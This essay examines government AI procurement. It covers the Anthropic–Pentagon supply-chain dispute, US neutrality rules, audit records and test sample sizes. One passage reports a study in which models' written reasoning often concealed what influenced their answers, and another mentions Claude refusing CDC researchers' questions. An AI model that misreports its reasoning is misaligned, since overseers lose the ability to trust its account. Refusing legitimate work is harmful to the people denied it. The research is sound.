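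Anthropic gave different reasons for restricting autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The reliability objection resembles a statement of the operational design domain, and a better model with good test results could remove it. The surveillance objection rests mainly on a view of what the law ought to forbid, so test results could not change it.

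### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

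Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

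According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. By then the department had retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models already in service, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

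The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge did.

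The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had reportedly asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Judge Lin had given both incidents much less weight. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

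According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court's majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company can't change the model after delivery. This reasoning may matter more in the long run because it could apply to any supplier of a language model, since they all shape their models' refusals in training. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy had played no part.

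A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the FASCSA designation stands and lets the department order contractors to remove Claude from defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

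At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still out of favour at the Pentagon but not across the government. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Days later, Anthropic opened its cyber security model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

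### What other suppliers accepted

On 1 May the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* names OpenAI, Google and Oracle among the companies that signed agreements that month. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

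OpenAI's published terms look a lot like the ones Anthropic wanted. In July the company said that its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Depending on how "direct" is interpreted, the ban might not cover a model that ranks targets while other software flies the drone. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained.

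Official policy is moving towards fewer limits of this kind. In June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 went further than the "any lawful use" wording in Hegseth's January strategy. War on the Rocks reports that the memorandum mandated an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology. OpenAI published its three bans a month later. The bans may be compatible with the memorandum because the department regards them as restating what the law and its own policy already forbid. If so, they add no restrictions today, and how far they would bind the department after a change of policy depends on their exact wording.

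Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits on the system come from statute, as government lawyers interpret it, rather than from specific contract terms. In the flood example, the analyst would get the list of cars. If legislators later banned such tracking, producing the list would breach the contract without anyone having amended it.

### The case for each side

Elected officials, unlike a supplier's executives, answer to voters for military decisions. The government also has a practical argument, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. If that account is right, the department's objection is understandable. With eight suppliers each setting its own limits,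 the same request might be allowed on one system and forbidden on another.

Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. War on the Rocks, which strongly criticises the department's own checks on AI, also identifies problems with leaving such policy to private firms.

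Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. Engineers routinely refuse to certify equipment beyond the limits they have tested, and few buyers treat that as an attempt to take command. War on the Rocks says no Pentagon office can independently evaluate these models at the scale required, so for now the supplier's warning may be the best evidence available. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have barely restricted its plans, although officials can reply that a veto matters even if nobody expects it to be used.

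Under both arguments, the department could simply buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The harder question is whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the product, and the two courts answered it differently under different laws.

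The FASCSA ruling might also discourage suppliers from being honest about limits. If declaring a limit can get a supplier excluded, its safest course is to declare none, but an official needs to know the limits when deciding whether to accept a system's remaining risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk too.

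### Government values in the contract

The US government has also written its own values into contracts for language models. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", says models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

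Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into purchasing rules. This is memorandum M-26-04 from the White House budget office, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies must ask the vendor for at least four things:

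- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For riskier uses, agencies can also ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters, results on bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. Agencies should make the relevant terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't bind national security systems, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. One White House rule requires agencies to collect suppliers' usage policies, and a separate one requires the defence department to drop suppliers whose policies limit it.

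The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that help staff choose which documents to request, word the solicitation and write the contract. Staff may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, and that the guidance also applies to subcontractors.

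As a requirement, M-26-04 is half complete. It names two properties and specifies the evidence to supply and the consequences of failure, but it sets no measure or threshold for either property. The 15-day period applies only to the supplier's reply.

### Whether truth and neutrality can be measured

Truth-seeking can be measured in part. Suppose an agency writes 1,000 questions, 800 with settled answers and 200 on matters where the records conflict. A model answers 760 of the first group correctly (95%) and admits uncertainty on 150 of the second (75%). As with the vehicle aid, the agency needs a threshold for each measure, because a model that said it was uncertain about everything would score 100% on the second.

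No model is likely to pass if "shall be truthful" means that every answer must be true. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a test on which leading models invented answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the agency still has to decide how many errors to tolerate and which answers count as settled. The second decision is easy for the date of a statute and much harder for the causes of crime.

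M-26-04 suggests testing neutrality with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might use 200 pairs, such as a request for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another for a speech in favour of a tax rise. If the model refuses 30 requests from one side (15%) and 6 from the other (3%), the gap is too large to attribute to chance, and the supplier has a specific problem to fix.

The method has limits. A model that refused all 400 requests would show no gap. Equal treatment is the right standard only when both requests deserve the same answer. If one party claims that crime rose last year and reliable figures show that it fell, a truthful model will contradict that party, and a simple paired test will count this as bias. The two principles then conflict, and the memorandum doesn't rank them. Whoever picks the 200 topics can also influence the score.

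The order makes neutrality harder to define by naming DEI as its example of a dogma and giving none from the other side. M-26-04 leaves the example out when it restates the principle. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, argues that compliance will probably make models worse, partly because companies may cut back on testing for bias to avoid any association with DEI. Without such testing, a problem like the benefit model's fourfold difference between groups would go unnoticed. M-26-04 doesn't forbid these tests, and it applies to other kinds of model only if the agency so decides, but a cautious supplier might still drop them.

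The neutrality rule is easier to defend as a rule about developers' conduct. Read this way, it forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements that are hidden from the user. Officials can find evidence of this in a model's standing instructions and training records, without having to agree on the neutral answer to any political question. On that reading, it is sensible to ask for documents instead of a score.

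It does depend on honest documents. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Lyskawa (2026) argues in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the Pentagon's wording is broad enough that officials could apply it unevenly and deter smaller firms. An official who dislikes an accurate answer could send a notice about it, and a supplier with its payment at stake might find it easier to change the model than to argue. The annual defence bill of December 2025 guarded against something similar. Toh reports that it told intelligence agencies not to treat its AI standards as authority to make vendors "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". That provision covers the intelligence agencies' own standards, so it would not protect a supplier who receives a notice under the Pentagon's guidance.

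## Auditability and the reconstruction of a decision

A system is auditable if it leaves enough reliable records for an independent person to reconstruct a decision and judge the result. The documents that an agency collects from a supplier describe a model in general, so they are little help in explaining a particular decision. If a model placed someone's claim near the top of the queue and an investigator then decided that she owed money, explaining what happened to her requires records made at the time.

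People often confuse auditability with three related properties. Transparency is openness about a system's existence, purpose and general workings. Explainability is the ability to say why the system gave a particular output, in terms a person understands. Traceability is the ability to follow the link between an output and the requirement, dataset or input that produced it, in either direction. Official texts do not separate these terms clearly. For example, the EU's expert group on AI put explainability under transparency in its 2019 guidelines, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts.

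A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A benefits department could publish its model's code but keep no record of the scores, so the model would be transparent but a claimant could never find out her own score. The vehicle aid might be traceable because every box is linked to an image, a model version and a training set, even if nobody can explain why it labelled a grain silo as a missile launcher. An investigator's screen might show "frequent changes of address" as the reason for a high score, but an auditor can't check that reason a year later if nobody saved it. A secret system can be auditable without being transparent if an inspector with security clearance can reconstruct its decisions.

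### Where the trace breaks

If the department used a hand-coded rule to flag any claim with a stated rent more than 20% above the local maximum for investigation, an auditor could trace a flagged claim to the line of code that flagged it, and then to the policy behind that line. A learned model might instead combine 31 facts about a claim using thousands of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a policy on rent.

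The British military directive, JSP 936, accepts the training algorithm and the data requirements as evidence in place of this lost link. Because the data now take the place of the design, they need the records that the design would have had. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires staff to document the provenance of data from collection until the AI ingests them, and to keep all data that influence the output under version control as strict as the AI's own. The provenance records must also cover test data and third-party data.

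All these clauses concern how a system was built. The public part of the directive doesn't expressly require a record of each output and what the operator did with it, although the ministry's other rules on records may. A project could document every training photograph and still have no record of which boxes an analyst saw on a given night. This omission is odd, because inputs, model versions and outputs can all be logged in a machine learning system.

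### Whether good performance can replace reasons

The ministry argues that unexplained decisions are tolerable. A neural network's designers may know thoroughly how it was trained and still be unable to explain one of its decisions in human terms. According to the directive, what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing can establish the overall risk, which officials can weigh against the benefits without an explanation of any single output. The directive also recommends, but does not require, that models give appropriate explanations and measures of uncertainty.

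The ministry's argument is mostly right for the vehicle aid. The analyst can see from the picture whether the box contains a vehicle. If the aid finds 92 of every 100 vehicles in tests that resemble the conditions of use, a commander can plan around that figure.

The argument is much weaker for a benefit claimant. About 30% of the 2,000 claims that the model selects contain an error, and the other 1,400 claimants have done nothing wrong. That rate may justify using the model, but it doesn't show whether any one claim contains an error. If the department stopped a claimant's money because of her score, the only reason it could give her would be that the model is usually better than chance.

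Selecting a claim for a check is different, though. Tax offices pick some returns at random and don't have to explain why. If the score only determines which files an investigator opens, and the investigator then finds undeclared income, that income is the reason for the decision. The claimant should get reasons for that finding and, for the selection, at least an assurance that the model used lawful factors and accurate data. Tested performance is therefore enough for an output that directs an official's attention, but not for one that itself deprives somebody of money or liberty. It is also not enough if an investigator treats a high score as evidence.

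Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Giving these explanations doesn't require anyone to interpret the numbers inside a model. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, limits the right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 1,400 people whom investigators cleared might not have been subject to such a decision.

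AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't already give a right to an explanation. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes that the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. A department with human investigators may therefore fall outside it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This standard is useful because a department could test it by planting errors in sample cases and checking whether a welfare adviser can find them from the explanations alone.

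The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows the harm that can follow when authorities fail to give reasons. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay their entire allowance. It selected applications for checking with a model whose inputs included nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed the selected applications received no information about why each had scored highly. Parents struggled to find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received blacked-out pages. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to disprove debts that nobody had properly explained. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

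The model was only part of the problem. Officials and judges applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole allowance over a small error. Better records would not have changed that, but a parent who learns which document is missing can at least send it.

### One record and one contested decision

A usable record has to cover the data, the model and the people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists model versions, the history of the datasets, and rules on how long to keep the records. Ordinary logs also capture inputs, outputs and times. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs miss many serious failures, which arise from the way people delegate work to the AI, oversee it and correct it. A record therefore needs to show what the operator saw and did. For the benefit model, it might look like this:

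| Field | Entry for one claim |
|---|---|
| Time | Scored 3 March, 02:14; opened 9 March, 10:32; decided 9 March, 10:41 |
| Model | Version 4.2, trained on dataset 2025-B (a language model would also need its prompt version) |
| Input | 31 values with the source and date of each, including "address changes in past year: 3" (housing register, 1 March) |
| Output | Score 0.24; rank 1,640 of 100,000; cut-off for investigation 0.22 |
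| Stated uncertainty | In testing, 24% of claims with scores from 0.20 to 0.28 contained an error |
| Shown to investigator | "High" and "frequent changes of address" |
| Investigator's actions | Opened the tenancy agreement; did not open the claimant's letter of 12 February; recorded an undeclared move and a debt of £1,900 |

The claimant appeals. She says that she moved only once and reported the move in her letter. An auditor checks the input against the housing register and finds that clerks had entered her new address in three ways, as "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road", "14B Mill Road" and "14/2 Mill Road". The auditor changes the number of moves from three to one and runs version 4.2 again. The score drops to 0.13, so with correct data the model would not have selected her.

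That doesn't determine whether the claimant owes the debt, since an investigation that starts by mistake can still uncover a real one. The auditor therefore reviews the investigator's work and finds that he spent nine minutes on the file and never opened the letter in which the claimant reported her move. She had declared the move, so the department has no grounds for the debt.

The second run also showed, in terms the claimant can understand, that three recorded moves put her above the cut-off and that one move would not have. Nobody had to interpret the model's inner workings to find this out. The test does not show why the model learned to treat moves as suspicious, or whether doing so is fair to people who rent. An auditor would have to compare many records to answer those questions.

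Suppose the department had not stored the input values because it assumed it could look them up later. By the time of the appeal, the housing register has merged the three versions of the address. The auditor finds one move, runs version 4.2 and gets 0.13, but the logged score is 0.24. The data may have changed, the department may have logged the wrong model version, or somebody may have altered the score, and the auditor can't tell which. The claimant could still win because of the unread letter, but nobody would discover the fault in the register, and other people whose addresses it had duplicated might have been selected for the same reason.

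An auditor who reruns a language model may get a different answer, even with a complete record of the inputs and settings. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, and repeated the task five times with identical settings. The topic changed at least once for 65 questions (5.42%), although the model was on its least random setting. The record therefore has to contain the original output as well.

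Yorke's own study also shows how easily records go missing. It originally covered 17 configurations of the model, but the raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment holding them was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight. Yorke had also requested the model by a general name, not a dated version, so she could not separate the effects of different settings from any changes to the model in the roughly five months between the main experiment and the repeat runs. A department that wrote only "GPT-4o" in the model field would have the same difficulty.

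### A language model's account of itself

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is not necessarily a reliable audit record, because it is itself an output of the model, and the steps it describes may not be the ones that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need to test the model in use before relying on its reasoning.

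In Yorke's 2026 tests, a model's confidence scores were much less useful for selecting answers for human review when the model wrote out its reasoning first. She tested a rule that sends an answer to a human reviewer if its score is below 0.99. In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and the remainder matched human coders' labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the model reasoned in writing, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the remainder were barely more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). The software may have read the score at a point before the final answer, so the results don't prove that reasoning makes models overconfident. Even so, a department could fill the "stated uncertainty" field with near-certain scores that barely help reviewers identify wrong answers.

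A department should still keep the written reasoning, because the investigator may have relied on it. An auditor can find out what influenced the model by changing one fact in the case and running the model again several times. Suppose a language model recommends investigating a claimant in 15 runs out of 20, but in only 6 out of 20 when the auditor changes nothing except her surname. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the surname very probably affected the recommendation, even if the written reasoning mentions only bank statements.

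### What European law requires organisations to log

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require listed high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs are meant to help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to help the supplier monitor it after sale, and to help the user monitor its operation. These purposes concern the system as a whole and do not include helping an individual find out what happened in her case.

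The Act lists minimum log contents for only one group of systems, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For other systems, the contents depend on the risk assessment and the intended purpose, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping mention "traceability" only once and don't define it. A supplier of the benefit model might log only a time, a claim number and a score, and argue that this was enough. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that it can still fail to support human oversight, which the Act requires separately.

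Suppliers and users must keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If a claimant contests a March score in October, the department may have lawfully deleted the log. The record may also be split, with the supplier holding the model's inputs and outputs and the department holding the investigator's actions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this problem is worse when several AI agents pass work to one another, because no single log captures the complete decision. A department can solve much of this in its contract by listing the fields to be logged, requiring its own copy of the supplier's logs, and keeping all records until the appeal deadline.

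### Registers and public auditors

A log is useful only to people who know the system exists. In Britain, central government departments are supposed to use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Yorke found that a record names an accountable role rather than a person, and describes how people can seek a review. The template allows departments to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so a reader may not learn which model a department uses.

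Many records also appear to be missing. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records as of January 2025, and more have appeared since. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, cites more than 1,500 British public-sector AI contracts, reportedly worth £3.35 billion. Many of those contracts would not need a record, so the two figures don't show how many are missing. Outsiders can't tell from the register either, because it lists only the tools departments have chosen to declare.

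Supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that audit government, can usually demand records that the public can't see. In 2020, those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK produced a joint guide to auditing machine learning. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first to be agreed internationally. Brazil has since joined them in producing a catalogue of checks, described in the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*. The catalogue covers a system from its governance and data through to change control and live operation, and a companion tool helps auditors collect evidence. Public bodies can use the catalogue to see what auditors will expect and start keeping the right records before an audit begins.

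The Netherlands Court of Audit was early to audit specific algorithms. According to the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, the Dutch auditors developed a framework in 2021 and applied it to nine government algorithms in 2022. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

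The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. In 2024, 70 public organisations surveyed by the Court of Audit reported 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which were in the register. SAI Israel (2026) coordinated a review by 12 European audit institutions of how well governments had prepared for AI, and announced the joint report in March. An audit of preparedness is useful, but it can't show whether a department could reconstruct a particular decision.

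### Secrecy, trade secrets and cost

Auditability doesn't require defence ministries to publish their records, and they can reasonably object that doing so would help an enemy. An auditor with security clearance can examine the records in a secure room and publish only the conclusions. JSP 936 allows for this kind of arrangement, since staff who have good reason not to give full visibility should find another way to provide sufficient understanding. However, this doesn't help the driver of a photographed truck, who will probably never learn that there is a record to contest.

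A buyer can address suppliers' worries about trade secrets by negotiating access rights before it signs. The directive recommends considering access to data and algorithms, as well as to the resulting models, when drafting contracts. Auditors often need less access than suppliers fear. In the Mill Road case, the auditor needed only to run version 4.2 with one value changed, which the supplier could allow without handing over the model. The supplier would have to keep version 4.2 available, though, so the contract should specify for how long.

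Storage costs vary widely. At five kilobytes per claim, a year of benefit records takes up about 500 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to keep. If the vehicle aid processes 10,000 images a day at 50 megabytes each, the images take up about 180 terabytes a year. The army could keep every flagged image and a random sample of the rest. It needs the sample because the vehicles the aid missed are in the unflagged images.

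Sampling also reduces auditors' workload, but it finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. An auditor who checks 30 records at random has about a 4% chance of finding no serious faults if 10% of records contain one, and about a 74% chance if 1% do. Random checks therefore can't replace the investigation of individual complaints. Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends periodic audits that can include expert technical evidence for court cases, and argues that members of the public should not bear the burden of spotting faulty systems.

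*Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that keeping records can also do harm. A detailed log of 100,000 benefit claims is a large store of sensitive personal data, and data protection law limits what the department may keep and for how long. Logging an investigator's actions also puts him under surveillance, which may change how he works. If he knows that auditors check which letters he opened, he may open them all without reading them.

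## Evaluation before use, from operating conditions to sample sizes

An audit can establish why an investigator opened a particular file, but only afterwards. An official who must approve a system before it is used has no decisions to audit, and may have little evidence beyond the supplier's claim that it works. A test can refute that claim only if the buyer has decided in advance the conditions in which the system should work, what counts as a failure, and how many failures in a given number of trials are too many.

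### An operational design domain for the vehicle aid

The contract clause for the vehicle aid covered its operational design domain (ODD) in one sentence, which would leave a tester with questions. Does an image from ten minutes before sunset count as daylight? How far away can the vehicle be? A fuller version might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the ODD | On the boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
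| Sensor | Named colour camera | Same camera, slightly out of focus | Any other camera, including thermal |
| Range | 2 to 6 km | 5.8 to 6.2 km | Beyond 6.2 km |
| Light | Sun more than 10° above the horizon | Sun at 8° to 10° | Dusk and night |
| Weather | Under 30% cloud, no rain or snow | 30% to 35% cloud | Heavy cloud, snow, smoke |
| Terrain | Open or lightly wooded | Edge of a forest | Dense forest, towns |
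| Vehicle types | Six listed types, at least half visible | Listed types, just under half visible | Unlisted types |

The aid can check some of these conditions itself. The camera records the range, and the time and position give the height of the sun. But the aid can't warn that an unlisted type of vehicle is present, because it has never learned to recognise one. Whoever plans the flights therefore has to know which vehicles the other side is using, and tell the analysts when a new one appears.

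The ODD should state the expected proportions of conditions as well as their limits, because the mix affects the score. Suppose the aid finds 96% of vehicles in the open and 70% of those among trees. If nine-tenths of the test vehicles are in the open, it scores 93.4% and passes the 90% threshold. If half the vehicles it encounters in service are among trees, it will find only 83% of all vehicles.

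The benefit model needs an ODD too. It might cover housing claims from tenants who applied online under this year's rules. If the rules change in April, every claim made after the change falls outside the ODD.

### What the British directive asks a test to show

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes between training, test and verification data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when they have trained it enough. A separate team then uses the verification data to check the trained model independently.

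The third set matters because developers tend to try many versions and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose they build 20 versions that would each find 90% of vehicles in the long run, and test them all on the same 500 vehicles. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will typically score between 92% and 93% by luck. On fresh data, it would score about 90%.

The directive also recommends checking that each subset has the same characteristics as the original dataset. This check catches a careless split, such as one that puts all the winter images in the training set, but it can't detect that the original dataset had no winter images.

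Verification and validation must cover the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. For the aid, an edge case might be a listed lorry with a civilian trailer, or a tank half in the shadow of a barn. Staff must also show that the system behaves safely outside the ODD, which in the invented contract means that the aid gives a warning and no flags. An aid that did this for every image would pass that test, so the buyer also needs to limit how often it may refuse images inside the ODD.

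Some of these cases are too rare or dangerous to photograph, so testers may simulate them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes an approach in which testers run thousands of simulated cases, then check in the real world that the system behaves the same way in the extreme ones. According to the guidebook, a simulation may lack some feature of the real environment that the model relies on but no human would notice. Simulating the whole system faithfully also requires running its actual software, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights. If the contract leaves them out, the government may have to pay for them later.

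British civil departments have a looser counterpart to JSP 936, which CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes as a modular framework, so not every project needs every test. Under the framework itself, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams should record performance targets at the planning stage and test more rigorously where the potential impact is greater. Each project sets its own numbers, as under JSP 936.

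### The military delta

Much military AI begins as a civilian product. JSP 936 tells staff to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military ones for the "military delta", the extra demands of military use. When they buy a civilian robotic or autonomous system that contains AI, they must identify the delta in its ODD. They must also test the AI to understand how far its performance drops outside the conditions its makers had in mind, which may have been benign.

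Suppose the vehicle aid began as software that counts lorries for motorway planners and finds 97% of them. The ministry's testers change one condition at a time. The figure falls to 94% for lorries in military paint, 89% for lorries parked off the road and 58% for lorries under netting. Netting is the main problem, so the ministry can pay for more training images, exclude netted vehicles from the ODD, or ask the risk owner to accept the misses. It should also test some combinations, because paint and distance might each do little harm alone but a lot together.

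The directive places this duty in its passage on robotic and autonomous systems, so a supplier might argue that it doesn't apply to software that only marks images. Even if that were right, the general duty to demonstrate performance across the ODD applies to both kinds of system and leads to much the same tests.

The largest difference between motorway and military use may be the presence of an enemy. Lorry drivers have no reason to hide from the planners, but a military opponent will try to deceive the aid, so adversarial testing is needed as well.

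### How many trials a claim needs

Under the clause about images outside the ODD, the ministry might accept the aid only if it wrongly raises flags on fewer than 1% of them. If testers show it ten such images and it handles all ten correctly, that is weak evidence that it meets the requirement, because an aid that fails on exactly 1% of such images would also pass all ten about 90% of the time.

To find out how many images would be enough, call the true failure rate p. The chance of success in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of success in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the ministry wants an aid with an unacceptable failure rate to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

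(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the ministry needs 299 trials without a failure. For p = 0.001, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation.

If the ministry allows one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure in n trials, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. When p is 0.01, the total first drops below 5% at 473 trials.

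| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test can be worth the money because it is less likely to reject a good system. An aid that fails once in 1,000 images has a tenth of the failure rate that the 1% claim allows, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so being rejected. If the ministry runs 473 trials and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this aid falls to about 8%.

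The ministry has to choose the plan before the test. A supplier whose aid fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single test on 299 images, but a 14% chance of passing at least once if it may take the test three times with fresh images. Switching to the one-failure plan after seeing a failure also raises its chance of passing.

The directive requires confidence to match risk, but the number of trials needed depends far more on the maximum failure rate allowed than on the confidence level. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 230 failure-free trials at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. If the ministry decided that the aid may mistake an ambulance for a military vehicle less than once in 1,000 times, it would have to find 2,995 suitable images of ambulances.

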